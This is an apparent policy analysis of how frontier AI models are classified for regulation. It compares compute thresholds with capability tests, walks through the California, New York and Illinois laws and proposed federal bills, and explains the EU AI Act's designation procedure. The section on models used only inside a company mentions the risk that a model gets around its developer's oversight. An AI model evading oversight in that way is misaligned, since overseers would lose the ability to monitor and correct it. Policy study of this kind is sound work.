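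All the other criteria try to approximate risk, which other industries limit directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can estimate that probability from long experience with aircraft parts. For AI, someone would have to estimate how many people want to carry out an attack, how much a model would help them, and how well the defences would hold. Koessler and colleagues think such estimates are still too unreliable to settle decisions about developing or releasing a model, and that strict limits would tempt companies to produce low estimates. They suggest using risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on capability tests. The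 same reasoning applies to deciding which models to regulate.

Regulators could avoid estimating risk by comparing new models with ones they already understand. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests regulating only models that are more capable than the best ones already shown to be safe, so the regulated class would shrink as regulators learned more. *Legal Considerations* finds a precedent in American chemicals law. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have manufactured in the country, and anything not on the list counts as new and needs permission. But models are harder to compare than chemicals. A new model could use less compute than a known safe one and still be more dangerous because of a better algorithm, so someone would have to judge which differences matter.

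### Three models under five tests

Three invented models show how much the choice of criterion matters. All are dense and general-purpose, and all are compared on the same day.

- **Model A** has 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It is eight months behind the best model on general benchmarks and unremarkable at hacking.
- **Model B** has 30 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. It is 15 months behind on general benchmarks, but its developer trained it heavily on security problems and it hacks as well as the leaders.
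- **Model C** has 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, which gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its developer used poor data, so it is 20 months behind and mediocre at hacking.

Suppose that a model qualifies under the cyber test if it can break into a realistic practice network without human help, and that only model B can.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Frontier | No | Frontier |
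| More than 10^26 FLOP | No | No | Frontier |
| Frontier Model Forum's 12-month comparison | Frontier | Frontier, because of its hacking scores | No |
| No more than a year behind the best | Frontier | No | No |
| Cyber capability test | No | Frontier | No |

Each of the five tests covers a different set of models, and every model passes at least one test and fails at least one. The 10^26-operation threshold covers only C, the least capable of the three on general benchmarks. The two time-based rules give different results for B because only the Forum's rule lets a model qualify through a high score on a dangerous skill.

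Some of the answers in the table are less certain than they look. C is only 20% above the 10^26 threshold. If a regulator allowed the same 30% margin as the Commission, C's developer could estimate 9.5 × 10^25 in good faith and stay outside the rules.

Whether B crosses the 10^25 FLOP line depends on the counting rules. Suppose 1 trillion of its 20 trillion training tokens came from a dense teacher model with 1 trillion parameters, and the developer kept only the best tenth of the teacher's output. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the teacher's full output of 10 trillion tokens would have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the data is private, B counts as about 2.4 × 10^25 under the EU's rules, well over the line. If the data is publicly accessible, the developer can leave out the compute used to generate it, and the same model falls below the line. Under the tenfold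 adjustment that Pistillo and Villalobos suggest for reused models, B would count as 3.6 × 10^25 whether the data is public or private.

Lawmakers can also combine criteria, and joining them with "or" can cover many more models than joining them with "and". A rule that covers models above 10^25 FLOP *or* with strong cyber capabilities would include all three. A rule that covers models above 10^25 FLOP *and* no more than a year behind the best would include only A. California's legislators switched from "or" to "and" in SB 1047. *Legal Considerations* explains that they dropped a capability clause, which would have widened the class, and replaced it with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which could only narrow it.

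### The dispute over compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler made a detailed case for compute thresholds in 2024. They accepted that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. But regulators have to choose which models to examine before anyone knows what the models can do, and developers can estimate compute by then. Compute is also easy to calculate and tends to rise with capability. It rises with cost too, so a high threshold spares small firms.

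Heim and Koessler would use compute only as an initial filter. A developer whose model exceeded the compute threshold would have to notify the regulator and study the model's risks, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needed. The regulator could require some precautions straight away, as long as it could lift any that proved unnecessary.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others, argued against compute thresholds the same year. Hooker questioned whether compute was a good proxy for risk and expected any fixed threshold to become obsolete quickly. In a passage that Pistillo and Villalobos quote, Hooker objected that many techniques greatly improve a model but are "completely ignored by compute thresholds" because they add nothing to total training compute. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter added that a threshold encourages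 companies to keep their models below it without making them less dangerous.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the thresholds' purpose. A filter can be useful even if it's a poor measure of danger, as long as it rarely misses a dangerous model. They also thought the filter would be hard to evade, since a developer who cuts compute will usually end up with a weaker model.

Their point about evasion holds only if the developer keeps using the same methods, and developers now have several alternatives, including distilling a stronger model or letting a model use more compute per answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. That is expensive for a product with millions of users but may be affordable for someone planning a few attacks.

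In his September 2024 veto message on SB 1047, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, questioned whether regulation should depend on cost and computation rather than on a system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that regulators would then have to test every new model for dangerous capabilities. The largest companies could afford this, but many start-ups could not, and most of the models tested would be obviously harmless. Cheap automated tests could screen out many of those models, but they would be another filter, and they could be used only after a model was trained.

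Much of the disagreement is about whether the filter should find the first model with a dangerous skill or every model with it. Transformer's argument was explicitly about the first. Leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute, so a new danger would probably appear above the threshold before it appeared below. If B learned to hack from a much larger teacher, a compute threshold could have alerted the regulator when the developer trained the teacher, but it would not help the regulator find B or the many similar models that might follow. If B's developer instead produced the skill through reinforcement learning on a small model, using little compute, the filter would miss the first model too.

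That last possibility has become harder to dismiss. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI still considers compute thresholds useful for identifying which models deserve scrutiny, because the developers who spend the most on compute will probably continue to produce the most capable models. It warns that thresholds could stop working even for this purpose if the compute that regulators count comes to account for only a small part of models' capabilities.

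By 2026 the critics had gained support. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose many authors include several from the institute where Heim and Koessler wrote their paper, uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, but concedes that proxies are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its threshold. Maldonado found no strong technical basis for either 10^25 or 10^26, and wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Such a definition would correct the classification of B and C, but Maldonado doesn't explain how a developer would know before training whether a model was covered.

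Even supporters of compute thresholds mostly see them as a stopgap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Issue Brief* on measuring compute that moving towards capability thresholds would be preferable, and that compute is a useful proxy until those are ready. The evidence supports keeping compute as one way to bring a model to a regulator's attention, but it no longer supports treating models below the threshold as safe to ignore.

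### Who is able to apply each test

The choice of criterion largely determines who decides which models count as frontier. A developer has all the figures needed to calculate its own training compute before anyone else does. A law that sets a compute threshold can therefore let developers classify their own models and have a regulator check the calculations. Most of the discretion then lies with whoever writes the rules for counting compute. For example, when the Commission chose to exclude a teacher model's training compute from the count, it kept some distilled models out of the regulated class without assessing any of them.

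A capability criterion can't be checked by arithmetic. The evaluator has to choose the tasks, the tools and how long to keep trying, and each choice can change the result. A developer could run the tests itself, but it would have a reason to stop trying before the model succeeded. An outside evaluator would need access to the model before release, preferably with its safeguards reduced, and the authority to decide what counts as a pass.

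Measuring distance from the best model is even harder for a developer, because it can't test its rivals' unreleased models. A government institute that has agreements with several companies might be able to. The Frontier Model Forum's definition avoids this problem by comparing models only with those that have been widely available for a year, so any member can apply it without a competitor's confidential information.

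Judging a model by its risk takes technical skill and a decision about how much danger the public should accept. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to make that decision, even though companies know their models better. An institute could estimate how much a model would help an attacker, but its testing expertise would not qualify it to decide how much help is acceptable.

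## A line in the statute that developers apply to themselves

The frontier AI laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois each set a numerical threshold and leave developers to work out whether their models are above it. No official examines a model and rules that it is frontier. The states therefore don't need testing laboratories, but they depend on the companies they regulate to tell them who is covered.

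### The placeholder of 2023

All three laws use the same number, 10^26 operations of training compute, which comes from President Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, October 2023). The order concerned "dual-use foundation models", which it defined mainly by the danger they posed. Such a model had at least tens of billions of parameters, worked in a wide range of contexts, and was very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or could easily be modified to become so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

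Nobody could apply that definition with confidence to a model still in training, so the order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 until the Secretary of Commerce could replace it. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

President Trump revoked Biden's order before the Commerce Department had replaced these figures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how his administration shifted its focus to winning the AI race with China while the states went on passing AI laws. The states made the order's temporary number their only test, dropping the danger-based definition, the minimum number of parameters and the separate threshold for biology.

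### What the three states wrote

California acted first, in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53. It relies on compute, as did SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, but it imposes much lighter duties.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The statute defines a foundation model in the usual way, but adds that the developer must have designed it for general output. Because integer operations count, a developer can't stay under the threshold by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic.

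The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. California's legislators thus rejected Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pre-training.

The law is less clear when one company fine-tunes another's model. A small firm might download an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and add a tiny amount of training of its own. The model plainly exceeds the threshold, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet it. The small firm has not, so on the most natural reading it is not covered.

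The same wording may leave a gap. Suppose one company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a sister company then adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, but neither company used that many. SB 53 combines the revenues of affiliated companies but doesn't say whether to combine their compute. A court might still close the gap, because the legislature told courts to interpret the act liberally to serve its purposes.

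None of the three laws mentions distillation. A developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 to have a teacher model write private training text for it. The European Commission would count both, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. In California, the developer could argue that writing text is not training, so its model is below the threshold.

SB 53 also has a higher tier for "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to this tier.

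New York's legislators started with a different second criterion. Their Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definitions almost word for word and exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state.

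Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its thresholds are the same, but its definition of a frontier developer omits the phrase about the compute that the person "has used". It is therefore less clear in Illinois than in the other two states whether a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model counts as a frontier developer.

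The laws differ more in what they require of a covered developer, as a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General for some reports |
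| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

South Korea follows this approach only in part. Its AI Basic Act makes cumulative training compute the trigger for safety duties but leaves the threshold to a presidential decree. Developers still calculate their own compute, but the government can change the threshold without new legislation.

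### How a developer finds out that it is covered

Suppose a company plans a general-purpose model with 800 billion parameters and will train all of them on 17 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, pre-training will take about 8.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the line. Planned reinforcement learning will add 2.5 × 10^25, for a total of about 1.07 × 10^26.

In California and New York, this company becomes a frontier developer on the day it starts training, because the definition includes anyone who has "initiated the training" and intends to use enough compute. If it had planned only the pre-training, the law would not have applied to it until it decided to do more training.

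Being covered adds few duties at first. The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, and it must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. "Catastrophic risk" means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer uses this definition to decide what to assess and report. A model counts as frontier if it exceeds 10^26, however harmless or dangerous it is.

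The first document the company must publish is a transparency report, due when it deploys the model. The report must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company.

Suppose the company has revenue of $450 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027. On 1 January 2028 it becomes a large frontier developer. It must then publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and add summaries of its risk assessments to its transparency reports. It must also register in New York and Illinois. In Illinois, its duty to hire an outside auditor begins 90 days after it qualifies.

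No official has to tell a company that it qualifies, so law firms advise their clients to find out for themselves. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) recommends checking both models and revenue against California's definitions, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives similar advice for New York. Latham & Watkins adds that companies below the thresholds should watch their growth, because the duties begin once they cross them.

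### Who would notice a mistake

The state laws do not require these documents to include the number of operations used in training. New York's registration form must cover the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The office that receives the form can ask for more, including compute, but the law does not require it to. A state official who wanted to check a developer's classification would have no declared figure to start from.

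In the example above, the company could undercount by 10% and arrive at 9.6 × 10^25, just under the line. This could happen without any dishonesty if its engineers misjudged how much of the chips' peak speed they achieved, or left out some of the attempts that the model generated during reinforcement learning. Unlike the European Commission's guidelines, the three state laws set no margin of error and no counting method. New York's office could supply both, because it has a general power to write rules for carrying out its act, but California gave its Office of Emergency Services no such general power.

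Employees are the people most likely to expose a wrong count. SB 53 protects "covered employees" who report a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but it defines them as staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the computing cluster and knows how long it ran may not qualify. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own.

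An outsider's estimate of a model's compute could expose a company that was over the threshold by a factor of five, but not one that was over by 7%. New York will publish a list of the large developers that have registered. A rival or a journalist could notice a missing name, but could not tell whether the company had too little compute or revenue to qualify, or hadn't filed. Illinois's auditors will have access to internal documents and might notice that a developer had left out a model, but they will audit only companies that have accepted that they are large frontier developers.

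Biden's order included a cross-check that the states left out. Anyone who acquired a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, with fast enough links between its machines, had to report its location and total power. At its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. The government would have known who owned the machines needed to exceed the threshold and could have asked the owners how they were using them. California's legislators seem to have recognised the weakness, since the state agency that reviews the definitions each year must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

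The penalties for a wrong classification are modest. Under all of the laws, the violation is the missing framework, report or registration, not the miscount itself, and the fine depends on how serious the failure was. In New York, the office can charge a large developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to register or to correct false information. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue for a large developer. The million-dollar penalties in California and New York apply only to large developers. A smaller developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under either act.

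### What Congress might change

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

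The FRONTIER Act is closest to the state laws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that Trahan decided to support that draft after the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, were announced. Yet the FRONTIER Act identifies frontier models by compute, so a model with the same abilities but too little training compute would fall outside it.

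The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set the line at 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the detailed rules and could raise the thresholds. Developers would still apply the line to themselves. The sections on definitions and rulemaking give CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing testing centre, no role in classification.

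The bill's size tiers differ from those in state laws. A large developer would be one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A very large developer would need $5 billion and $10 billion, respectively. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI development spending over three years would be large under the bill, but not under any of the state laws. A laboratory that spent as much but had no revenue would not count as large under the bill, because a developer has to meet both conditions.

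The bill would increase the penalties for developers that don't report themselves. Starting one year after enactment, a large developer would have to register within 90 days of qualifying or face a penalty of $10,000 for each day without a current registration. Any frontier developer, large or small, could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation of the transparency rules. The information the bill lists for registration, though, again covers names, addresses, owners and contacts but not compute.

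An official would decide on a particular model only in an emergency. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This power would cover only models above the compute line, so if a developer had wrongly classified its model as below the line, a dispute over the compute calculation would probably come before any discussion of the danger.

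The July version would also have replaced the frontier safety rules in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer reports that the revised version would not override stronger state laws, and that it sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers could therefore have to check themselves against both federal and state tiers.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The Commerce Department regulator would then routinely decide about individual models, which no state official does now. Someone would still have to determine which models needed approval, and if developers did so themselves, the regulator would see only the models they classified as needing it.

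The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It appears to be the proposal that three House members announced in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The evaluators could compare a developer's count with its training records if the law gave them access. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

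Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which *Politico* published in October. The Next Web reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge would therefore make the final decision, instead of CAISI or a Commerce Department official. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording that overrides state laws.

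### Models that never leave the company

A developer can train a powerful model and use it only for its own work, for instance to write code or help build the next model. The state laws cover such a model because they classify models by their training, whether or not the developer releases them.

But the public may never hear of the model. A transparency report is due only when the developer deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. Offering it to a few selected customers counts as deployment, but giving access to a testing body such as CAISI doesn't, because the three laws exclude access given mainly for evaluation.

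Large developers' safety frameworks must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can choose a different schedule and inform the state, while New York's office has to agree to it. Officials must keep the summaries confidential, and the laws exempt them from public records requests.

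A quarterly summary could arrive after a developer has used a model extensively. It also reports the developer's own assessment, and the laws do not provide for state officials to test the model. Smaller frontier developers do not have to send summaries. A company with little revenue and a very capable internal model might have no contact with the state unless something went badly wrong.

The FRONTIER Act would keep the quarterly summaries and, for very large developers, add licensed verifiers to examine internal use as well as public releases. The Secretary of Commerce could also restrict a model's internal use in an emergency. Developers in the smaller tiers would not have a licensed verifier, so the secretary would probably depend on the developers' own reports to learn of an emergency.

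### Dangerous models below the line

The California Legislature chose to spare smaller companies for now, knowing that its definition could miss some dangerous models. In the findings at the start of SB 53, it warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

That choice has become harder to defend as developers get more capability from each operation. Model B, the invented example from the comparison of criteria, hacks as well as the leading models after a training run of only 3.6 × 10^24 operations. Its training run could be 27 times as large and still fall below the threshold in all three states. Its developer would not have to assess whether it could carry out a cyberattack, or tell anyone if it did.

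Biology is an even clearer omission. Biden's order would have covered a model trained on DNA sequences at 10^23 operations. The state laws have no such threshold, and they would not cover many biological models of any size, because those models are not general-purpose. In this respect the laws are narrower than the Bletchley definition.

SB 53 does cover models below the threshold in two small ways. It encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving their other foundation models, and its whistleblower protections extend to warnings about any foundation model. Both apply only at companies that have trained a model above 10^26 operations, so neither would help with a dangerous model from any other company.

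### The defence of a fixed number

A compute threshold lets developers determine before training whether the law will cover a model, without a ruling from an official. Investors and lawyers can read the same figure. Because the three states use the same thresholds, one calculation is almost always enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the states have in effect set a national standard, since developers will offer advanced models nationwide.

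This certainty is weakest near the 10^26 threshold, where the missing rules on counting matter most. A 30% error makes no difference for a company at 10^24 or 10^27. If only a few models fall close to 10^26, most developers can easily tell which side they are on, and the states could help the rest by publishing a counting method.

The arrangement is also cheap for states. California assigned the reports to an emergency-management office, which can receive them without a machine-learning laboratory. New York and Illinois charge large developers the cost of running their schemes. A state that wanted to test every general-purpose model for dangerous abilities would need scarce specialists, secure computers and access to unreleased models. But part of the saving comes from not checking the counts developers declare, and auditing even a few would use up some of it.

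Defenders can also argue that the line has democratic authority, because elected legislators chose it in public after hearing from those it would affect, and voters who dislike it know who chose it. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 lists Anthropic and AI safety groups among the bill's supporters, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, among its opponents. The state senate approved the final bill 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

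The argument is stronger for the decision to regulate than for the 10^26 threshold. Legislators in New York debated the second criterion and replaced the $100 million training cost with $500 million in revenue. But the 10^26 threshold came from an executive order whose drafters meant the number to last only until officials worked out something better. Adopting it made the laws easy to align and gave the number a democratic mandate, but did not improve its technical basis.

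How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the law requires of a covered developer. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules. If the main duties are to publish documents and report incidents, misclassifying a model usually leads to a missing report, and many leading developers already publish much of this material voluntarily. Under an approval rule like the one in the MONITOR Act, a developer that undercounted its training compute could release a dangerous model without any review and gain time on its competitors. Congress would then need, at a minimum, to make developers declare their training compute and to give someone the power to inspect the supporting records.

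## Designation by a regulator: the European Union's procedure

The European Union's AI Act has both checks that American state laws lack. A developer must report a model that crosses the compute threshold, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand the records behind the compute figure. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold or that its developer failed to report. By early December 2026 it had announced no designations, though it had been able to enforce the rules for only four months.

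Under the EU's AI Act, providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A provider is the company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name, even if another firm trained it.

### Two routes into the class

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets two conditions, and a model needs to meet only one. The first is having "high impact capabilities", which the Commission's answers to common questions define as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is almost the wording agreed at Bletchley, but the EU also chose an authority to interpret the phrase and gave it an initial compute threshold. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a figure the Commission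 can amend.

A model meets the second condition if the Commission decides that it has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in the first. This route exists for models that may be dangerous despite modest training compute.

Read literally, the first condition also covers a model below 10^25 FLOP that performs as well as the leading models. But the Commission has said it doesn't expect developers to notify it of such models, or to comply with the extra duties, unless it designates them.

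The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no changes to Article 51 or Article 52, which contains the procedure.

### Notification and the right to object

Suppose a developer decides on 1 March 2027 to train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before a large pre-training run, so the developer already knows that its model will cross the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer has two weeks, until 15 March, to notify the Commission and supply the supporting information. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, early notice matters most for open-source models because the rules may be harder to apply after release.

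The developer can argue in its notification that the model should stay out of the class. It must show with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If it does not, the Commission must reject the argument.

The Commission's guidance describes which arguments against classification might succeed, such as evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Safeguards generally don't help. Training a model to refuse hacking requests may make the risk acceptable, but in the Commission's view the risk is still there, so the model stays in the class.

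In March 2027 this developer has no model to test yet, but it could submit forecasts or results from smaller models. The Commission says it may consider evidence that arrives after the notification, and that its decision may set conditions for reconsidering the question. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, even while the Commission is considering the objection, and Article 52 sets no deadline for its answer. If the Commission accepts the objection, the duties stop applying from that day.

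The Commission also treats every version that a developer builds from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the versions have different names. Later reinforcement learning therefore adds to the original compute total, and a model can cross the threshold after its release. The same interpretation can delay compliance. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a "new" model released in late 2026 may still have that grace period if it comes from the same pre-training run as one of them, though outsiders often can't tell whether it does.

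A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original training compute, and the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP.

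### Designation and the seven criteria

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a *qualified alert*, a formal warning from a panel of independent scientists. *Article 90* allows the panel to send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and identify a contact at the developer.

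A cross-reference in Article 52 mentions designation after an alert about a concrete risk but omits alerts that a model belongs in the class, which seem the more obvious grounds for designation. The omission probably makes no practical difference, since the Commission can designate a model without an alert.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Developer | Two weeks after the model crosses 10^25 FLOP, or after the developer knows it will | That the model meets the threshold |
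| Objection | Developer | With the notification, though the Commission may accept later evidence | Substantiated arguments that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk |
| Ruling on the objection | Commission | None | Whether the developer has made its case |
| Designation of a model that the developer failed to report | Commission | None | That the model presents systemic risks |
| Qualified alert | Scientific panel | None for the panel; the AI Office then has two weeks to process it | Reason to suspect a concrete risk or that the model belongs in the class |
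| Designation under Annex XIII | Commission | None | Capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models |
| Request for reassessment | Developer | No sooner than six months after the designation, or after a decision to maintain it | Objective, detailed and new reasons |
| Court challenge | Developer | Two months after notice of the decision | A legal error, or a conclusion that the evidence can't support |

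The Act doesn't translate "equivalent" into a score or a probability. It refers the Commission to Annex XIII, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces. There are seven criteria:

- **Number of parameters.** A larger model can usually store more knowledge and skills, but this is a weak guide when small models learn from large ones.
- **Quality or size of the training data.** Officials can count tokens. They can also consider whether the developer selected the data well, or chose it to teach a dangerous skill.
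- **Training compute.** This includes indirect measures such as the cost, duration or energy use of the training, which help when nobody has disclosed the number of operations.
- **Types of input and output.** The Commission compares a model with the state of the art for its type, such as text or images, and can take account of unusual data such as biological sequences.
- **Benchmarks and evaluations.** These cover how many tasks the model can do without further training, how easily it learns new ones, how autonomous it is, and which tools it can use.
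- **Reach in the EU market.** The Act presumes a high impact if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to the model.
- **Number of registered end-users.** This is a rough guide to how many people a fault could affect.

Only the fifth criterion directly measures what a model can do. The first three describe how the developer made it, and the last two describe how widely people use it. Recital 111 of the AI Act calls for an "overall assessment", so a model doesn't have to meet most of the criteria, and a high value on one doesn't automatically put it in the class.

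### How the Commission might designate model B

Model B, from the comparison of criteria, is a small hypothetical model that matches the leading models at hacking but trails them on general benchmarks. Suppose none of its training data was private text from a larger model, so its training compute is 36% of the EU's threshold. Suppose also that it handles only text and code and has 4,000 registered business users in the EU and 300,000 registered end-users.

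The Commission's case would rest mainly on the fifth criterion. Evaluators gave B ordinary hacking tools, and it broke into a realistic practice network without human help. Otherwise, only the leading models can do this. The data would also support the case, because the developer deliberately collected security problems. Officials would have to concede that the model is small, used little compute and falls well short of the 10,000-business threshold. They could argue that these facts matter less for cyberattacks, because one user can attack many victims.

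The developer would argue that the law requires capabilities equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and that B matches them in one skill but trails them in nearly everything else. It might add that the practice network had weaker defences than real ones, or that the evaluators had better tools than its customers do. Arguing that B tends to refuse hacking requests would be a weak defence if the Commission treated safeguards as it does when developers object to the presumption.

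The dispute would be about whether one dangerous skill is enough for designation, which the governments at Bletchley left open and the Act doesn't explicitly settle. The Commission has the better argument on the purpose of the rules, since the second route covers equivalent impact as well as capabilities, and a model that can break into networks could have the impact of a much larger one. But the developer has a fair point about the wording, because designating a model for a single skill makes the comparison with "the most advanced models" much looser.

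Article 52 gives the developer no separate right to object before a designation of this kind, but under general EU law anyone facing an adverse individual decision has a right to be heard first and to receive reasons.

Suppose the Commission designates B on 1 March 2027. The developer has about two months to challenge the decision in court, and from 1 September it can ask the Commission to reassess. The request must rely on reasons that have arisen since the designation. A claim that the original test was badly designed would probably not qualify, so the developer would have to raise it in court in the spring. If the Commission maintained the designation on 1 December, the developer could ask again from 1 June 2028.

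If the leading models have become much better at hacking by September 2027, the developer might have a good new argument that B no longer matches them. B would still be as dangerous as on the day it was designated, unless defences had improved. The Commission could reply that reassessment depends on whether the model still presents systemic risks. Its decision would show whether the class is for models near the frontier or for models above a fixed level of danger.

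The right to request reassessment covers only models that the Commission designated under Annex XIII. A developer whose model entered the class through the compute threshold has no such right in Article 52 if the Commission rejects its objection. The developer would have to go to court or hope that the Commission is willing to consider new evidence.

### The officials, the scientists and the judges

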